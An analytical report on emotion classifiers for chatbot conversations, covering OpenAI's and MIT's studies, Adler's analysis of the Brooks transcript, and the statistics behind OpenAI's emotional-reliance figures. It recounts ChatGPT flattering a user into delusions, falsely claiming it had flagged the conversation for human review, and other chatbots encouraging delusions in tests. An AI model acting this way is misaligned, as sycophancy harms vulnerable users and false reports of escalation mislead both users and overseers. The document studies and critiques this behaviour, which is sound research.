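More surprisingly, the assistant classifiers activated more often in text than with either voice, including the one designed to be engaging. Part of the reason may be the text model's ordinary personality. The Expression of Desire classifier may also contribute, because its prompt is broad enough that a written reply can activate it by ending with a polite invitation to continue the conversation. Phang and colleagues warn that many of the classifiers measure the model's side of the conversation, regardless of what the user does.

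As on the platform, heavier users had more cues in their conversations. So did people who had reported more loneliness or less social contact at the start. This second finding is in some ways the better evidence for the classifiers, because the loneliness scores came from a standard questionnaire that participants filled in before talking to the chatbot.

However, Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for the starting scores on emotional dependence and problematic use. Two of the five top-level classifiers, Potentially Dependent and Problematic Use, have names that suggest they measure these things. But a person can feel a strong need for the chatbot and never mention it, or use it compulsively for everyday topics such as football. A positive label from either classifier also doesn't mean that the person would score high on the questionnaire.

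### Voice by choice and voice by assignment

The trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, did not clearly reproduce the large gap between the two seen on the platform. Phang and colleagues therefore think the platform gap arises because people who want emotional contact choose voice.

Such a choice could easily produce a gap of that size. Suppose that people looking for comfort account for 10% of voice conversations but only 2% of text conversations, and that cues appear in 80% of their conversations and 1% of everyone else's, in either mode. The activation rate would then be 8.9% for voice and 2.6% for text, more than three times as high for voice, even though speech had no effect on anyone.

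The trial does not prove that this is the whole explanation. Its voices had altered personalities, nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT by voice before, and many were talking to it because they were paid to. Speech might matter more to someone who has grown used to it, or who turns to it at a bad moment. One result is also evidence against this explanation. Among participants with no set task, those with the engaging voice were significantly more likely to use ChatGPT for casual conversation and small talk. They had not chosen the voice, so the mode seems to have changed what they talked about. Small talk is not the same as emotional attachment, but its share also grew with usage time among the participants with no set task.

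Self-selection probably explains much of the platform gap, though voice itself may also lead some people to use ChatGPT more conversationally. The MIT Media Lab advises against generalizing from the two studies, which seems right, especially for voice.

### Counting messages instead of conversations

Fang and colleagues count activations by message, while Phang and colleagues count them by conversation, to match the platform study. The two counts can rank the same groups in opposite orders.

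Text and voice can rank differently depending on whether cues are counted per message or per conversation. For example, if 5% of the assistant's messages contain an emotional cue in text and 2% do in voice, text has the higher rate per message. But if a text conversation has 10 assistant messages, a voice conversation has 40 shorter ones, and cues occur independently, then 40% of text conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 55% of voice conversations (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) contain at least one cue. Such a difference in the number of messages is plausible in the trial, because people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. A rate per message suits questions about the model's style, while a rate per conversation is closer to how often a person encounters any cue. A reader who compares figures from the two reports has to check which rate each figure is.

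The MIT Media Lab also added its own SocialClassifiers, which can distinguish warm answers that support the user from those that overstep. OpenAI's EmoClassifiersV1 can detect that an assistant asked a personal question, but has no label for whether the question was considerate or intrusive.

Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions in the conversations. But they found no significant differences between the same conditions in questionnaire measures of loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use. A change in the labels, even a real one, therefore did not lead to a measurable change in these outcomes within the month.

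## How the classifiers and their successors were used after release

Both of OpenAI's studies used the classifiers to describe groups of people. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, ran some of the released classifiers on one man's conversation with ChatGPT and published his analysis in October 2025.

### The Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had been asking ChatGPT for a couple of years about such things as weight loss and whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025, Michigan Public (2026) reports, he asked it a question about pi. Over the next three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had found a new kind of mathematics, that it could bring down the internet, and that the fate of the world rested on him. The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks had no history of mental illness.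 Nolan (2025) writes that he broke free of these beliefs with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It answered that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review, but it can do neither. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, according to the extract from Adler's report in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025).

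Adler found that OpenAI's own classifiers would have flagged Brooks's conversation, although ChatGPT had made up the flags it claimed to have raised. He obtained the full transcript from Brooks and ran the classifiers on parts of it. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

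The two labels most likely come from EmoClassifiersV2, whose 53 prompts OpenAI published in the same release as EmoClassifiersV1. None of the 25 labels in EmoClassifiersV1 concerns agreement or flattery, and its six classifiers for assistant messages look for things like pet names, neediness and claims of sentience. The labels could also come from the Media Lab's SocialClassifiers, but Zeff credits OpenAI's classifiers, as does Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Neither journalist names the classifier set or the model that ran the prompts.

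The result is therefore not evidence that V1 works. V1 might well have missed the main problem in this case, ChatGPT's weeks of praise for Brooks's mathematics, because none of its classifiers checked for praise. Brooks's distress towards the end would probably have activated the Vulnerability classifier.

### Whether OpenAI could have caught it

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI had released the classifiers in March, two months before the episode. Zeff notes that OpenAI had called the research a first step and had not committed to using the tools, and that it was unclear whether any safety classifiers were running on ChatGPT's conversations at the time. A New York Times article, extracted in *Chatbot Psychosis*, partly answers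 this. It reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI's safety researchers came away from the company's own study with the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the article's reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

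OpenAI responded to Adler's findings in a statement to Nolan, saying that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't address Adler's point about what OpenAI could have noticed in May.

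Mistaken labels are probably not the main weakness in Adler's argument. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the messages that show unwavering agreement and wrongly flags 30% of those that don't. A flagged share of 85% would then mean that about 85% of the messages really did show it. Even if it wrongly flagged 60% of the others, the true share would be 71%. (This assumes that the 200 messages are typical of the transcript, and Zeff does not say how Adler picked them.)

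Adler chose the transcript because he already knew how the episode had ended, and the reported figures don't include the rate of "unwavering agreement" in conversations that ended well. That rate might also be high when ChatGPT keeps confirming a pupil's correct answers or helps someone brainstorm names for a bakery. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show whether a filter based on this label could have singled out Brooks, because ChatGPT may have agreed with nearly everyone that spring.

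In that second case, though, the classifiers would still have shown that something was wrong with the model, and OpenAI could have checked this without identifying any users. If an update raised the rate of unwavering agreement from 40% to 50% of ChatGPT's messages, comparing random samples of 1,000 messages from before and after the update would almost certainly reveal the change, since the standard error of the difference is only 2.2 points. EmoClassifiers are much better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to finding individuals, because the comparison requires only the statistics about patterns that Phang and colleagues claim to provide.

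### From cues to emotional reliance

On 27 October 2025, a few weeks after Adler's report, OpenAI published figures for a new safety category, emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) applies the term to users who may be so exclusively attached to the model that their relationships, well-being or obligations suffer. OpenAI says the category builds on its prior work, but does not say whether it reuses any EmoClassifiers prompts. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models.

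The post contains several figures for emotional reliance, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | No earlier figure |
| About 80% fewer failing replies | Estimated failures in recent real use | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 |
| 97% of replies compliant | Automated scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 50% for the earlier GPT-5 |
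| 42% fewer undesired answers | Experts' ratings (507 in the sample) | GPT-4o |

Only the first row describes something similar to V1. The other rows describe assessments of ChatGPT's replies against a standard of good behaviour that OpenAI wrote with advice from clinicians, whereas V1 records whether a cue occurred without assessing whether it did any harm.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The reply that OpenAI presents as good thanks the user, says ChatGPT is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. V1's Prefer Chatbot classifier should activate on the user's message, and its Personal Questions classifier should probably activate on the reply, because the reply asks about the user's feelings. A model that handles such moments well could therefore score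 as more emotionally engaging under V1 than one that changes the subject. If a safety team only tried to lower V1's activation rates, it might train the model not to give the good reply.

The 97% score comes from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to provoke bad replies, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. Failures on this test fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. The experts' ratings improved much less, with a 42% reduction in undesired answers. If half of the older model's answers had been undesired, that reduction would still leave 29%. The two results don't contradict each other, because they use different baselines and possibly different conversations, but the automated score alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

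Nor do the experts fully agree about what a good reply is. When clinicians judged whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. A common way to allow for this is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If two clinicians each call half of the replies undesirable, they agree by chance 50% of the time, and OpenAI's range becomes a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but gives only the raw percentages. So "97% compliant" means that replies followed OpenAI's guidelines, as an automated grader read them. It can't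 mean that 97% of replies would satisfy any given clinician.

### How many of the flagged users are real cases

According to Santa Clara University, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these figures, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. An error of a fraction of a percentage point can change that number a great deal.

If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, a detector with 90% sensitivity would correctly flag 135 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 998 people. Only 135 of the roughly 1,130 flagged users, or 12%, would be true cases.

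Even a modern language model could easily have a specificity of only 99% when used to count users each week. If it wrongly flags only one message in 10,000, and a person sends 100 messages a week, the chance of at least one false flag that week is about 1%. OpenAI doesn't say how many flagged messages it takes to count a user. Requiring several would remove many false alarms but would miss people who reveal their attachment only once.

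A detector like the one in this example would have flagged 1.1% of users, so OpenAI's figure of 0.15% cannot be a raw count of flags from such a detector. If it is a raw count from a more specific detector, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, and the true share could still be much lower. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, for example, a flagged share of 0.15% corresponds to a true share of about 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, or had people check a sample, but the post does not describe either.

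In a footnote, OpenAI compares this kind of detection to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially and that later measurements may not be comparable.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Showing 998 people who are fine a reminder to take a break does little harm, but having staff read their conversations would be a serious intrusion. It would also give up the main protection of the platform study, in which nobody read the chats. Adler suggested that OpenAI scan its products for users at risk. Anyone building such a system has to decide what a flag will lead to before choosing a threshold.

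### Checking labels against human readers

No outside group appears to have published an accuracy test of either set of EmoClassifiers. The closest is a test of the same method with other prompts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They wrote 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model read each message with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 7 as a positive for most codes, but required a 9 for the codes about harm and a few others to reduce false alarms.

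The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.566. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.613, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The model therefore did nearly as well as a person, though the comparison slightly favours the model because the majority view of three people is more consistent than the view of one. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the questions, since people who had helped to write the codes and had been through three rounds of revision still often differed on whether a message fitted one.

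The model had flagged half of those 560 messages, so the sample contained far more positives than a random one would. For two sensitive codes, the researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%).

The second result illustrates OpenAI's problem. The 133 flags make up about 0.03% of all the messages, the same share that OpenAI gives for emotional reliance. Only 51 of the flags were wrong, about one for every 7,700 messages in the logs, but that was more than a third of all flags. These logs came from people in crisis. Violent thoughts are presumably rarer in ordinary conversations, so with the same error rate, an even smaller share of flags there would be correct. Moore and colleagues checked only the messages that the model had flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed.

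In January 2026, OpenAI described on its alignment blog how it uses models to look for failures in real conversations. In one case, a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The model flagged possible emotional distress because the user had mentioned being distressed in the messages meant for the other person. This may have been an understandable misreading, since the distress could have been real or part of the pitch. V1's template includes an instruction to ignore fictional stories, but no rule for messages that may be insincere.

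Moore and colleagues also offer the closest comparison for Adler's figures. Across the 19 logs, chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. The Brooks transcript therefore looks like a severe example of a pattern also found in other harmful cases. The researchers say their codes are not meant to be unique to delusional conversations, and neither their study nor Adler's analysis includes a group of unharmed users to show how often ChatGPT flatters people who come to no harm.

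### What OpenAI has disclosed

The day after OpenAI's October post, the New York Times published an opinion article by Adler. According to Santa Clara University, he had already called for AI companies to disclose more, while warning that they tend to publish findings that make them look good. The university points out that OpenAI used the post's subtitle to announce a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short.

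The criticism applies especially to emotional reliance. Adler could test the Brooks transcript only because OpenAI had published the EmoClassifiers prompts. For the newer category, the post gives a one-sentence definition and two example messages, but not the full guidelines, the detector's prompts or its error rates. It also gives no earlier prevalence figure, so readers can't tell whether attachment to ChatGPT was rising or falling. OpenAI urged caution because the conversations are rare and its methods are still changing, which justifies doubting the precision of the figures more than it justifies withholding the full definition. Keeping the test conversations private is easier to defend, because a model trained on them would pass the tests without having improved.

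Outside researchers can still test the released models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab behind the earlier trial found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises. It still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. That problem is close to the centre of emotional reliance, so the finding fits poorly with a score of 97%. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had delusions. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that the newer ChatGPT model and Claude responded with restraint, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. This result supports OpenAI's claim of progress on delusions but provides little evidence about attachment.

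### What a label of dependence can mean

Most of the harm described in OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance happens outside the chat. A classifier that uses only the chat text is likely to miss a user who has stopped answering friends' calls without mentioning it to ChatGPT, and is likely to flag one who tells ChatGPT every night that it understands them better than anyone but still goes out to dinner with friends.

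The trial's questionnaire also took its criteria for emotional dependence from research on relationships between people. Phang and colleagues' glossary lists "intense longing for partner" among these criteria. A label cannot establish whether a strong wish to talk to a chatbot is the same condition or a habit that resembles it.

Users' behaviour provides limited evidence of dependence. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, were followed on average by more than twice as much further conversation as other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who already intended to have a long role-play session may have been more likely to write such messages. Establishing dependence would require asking users whether they had tried to stop and failed, and what they had given up to continue.
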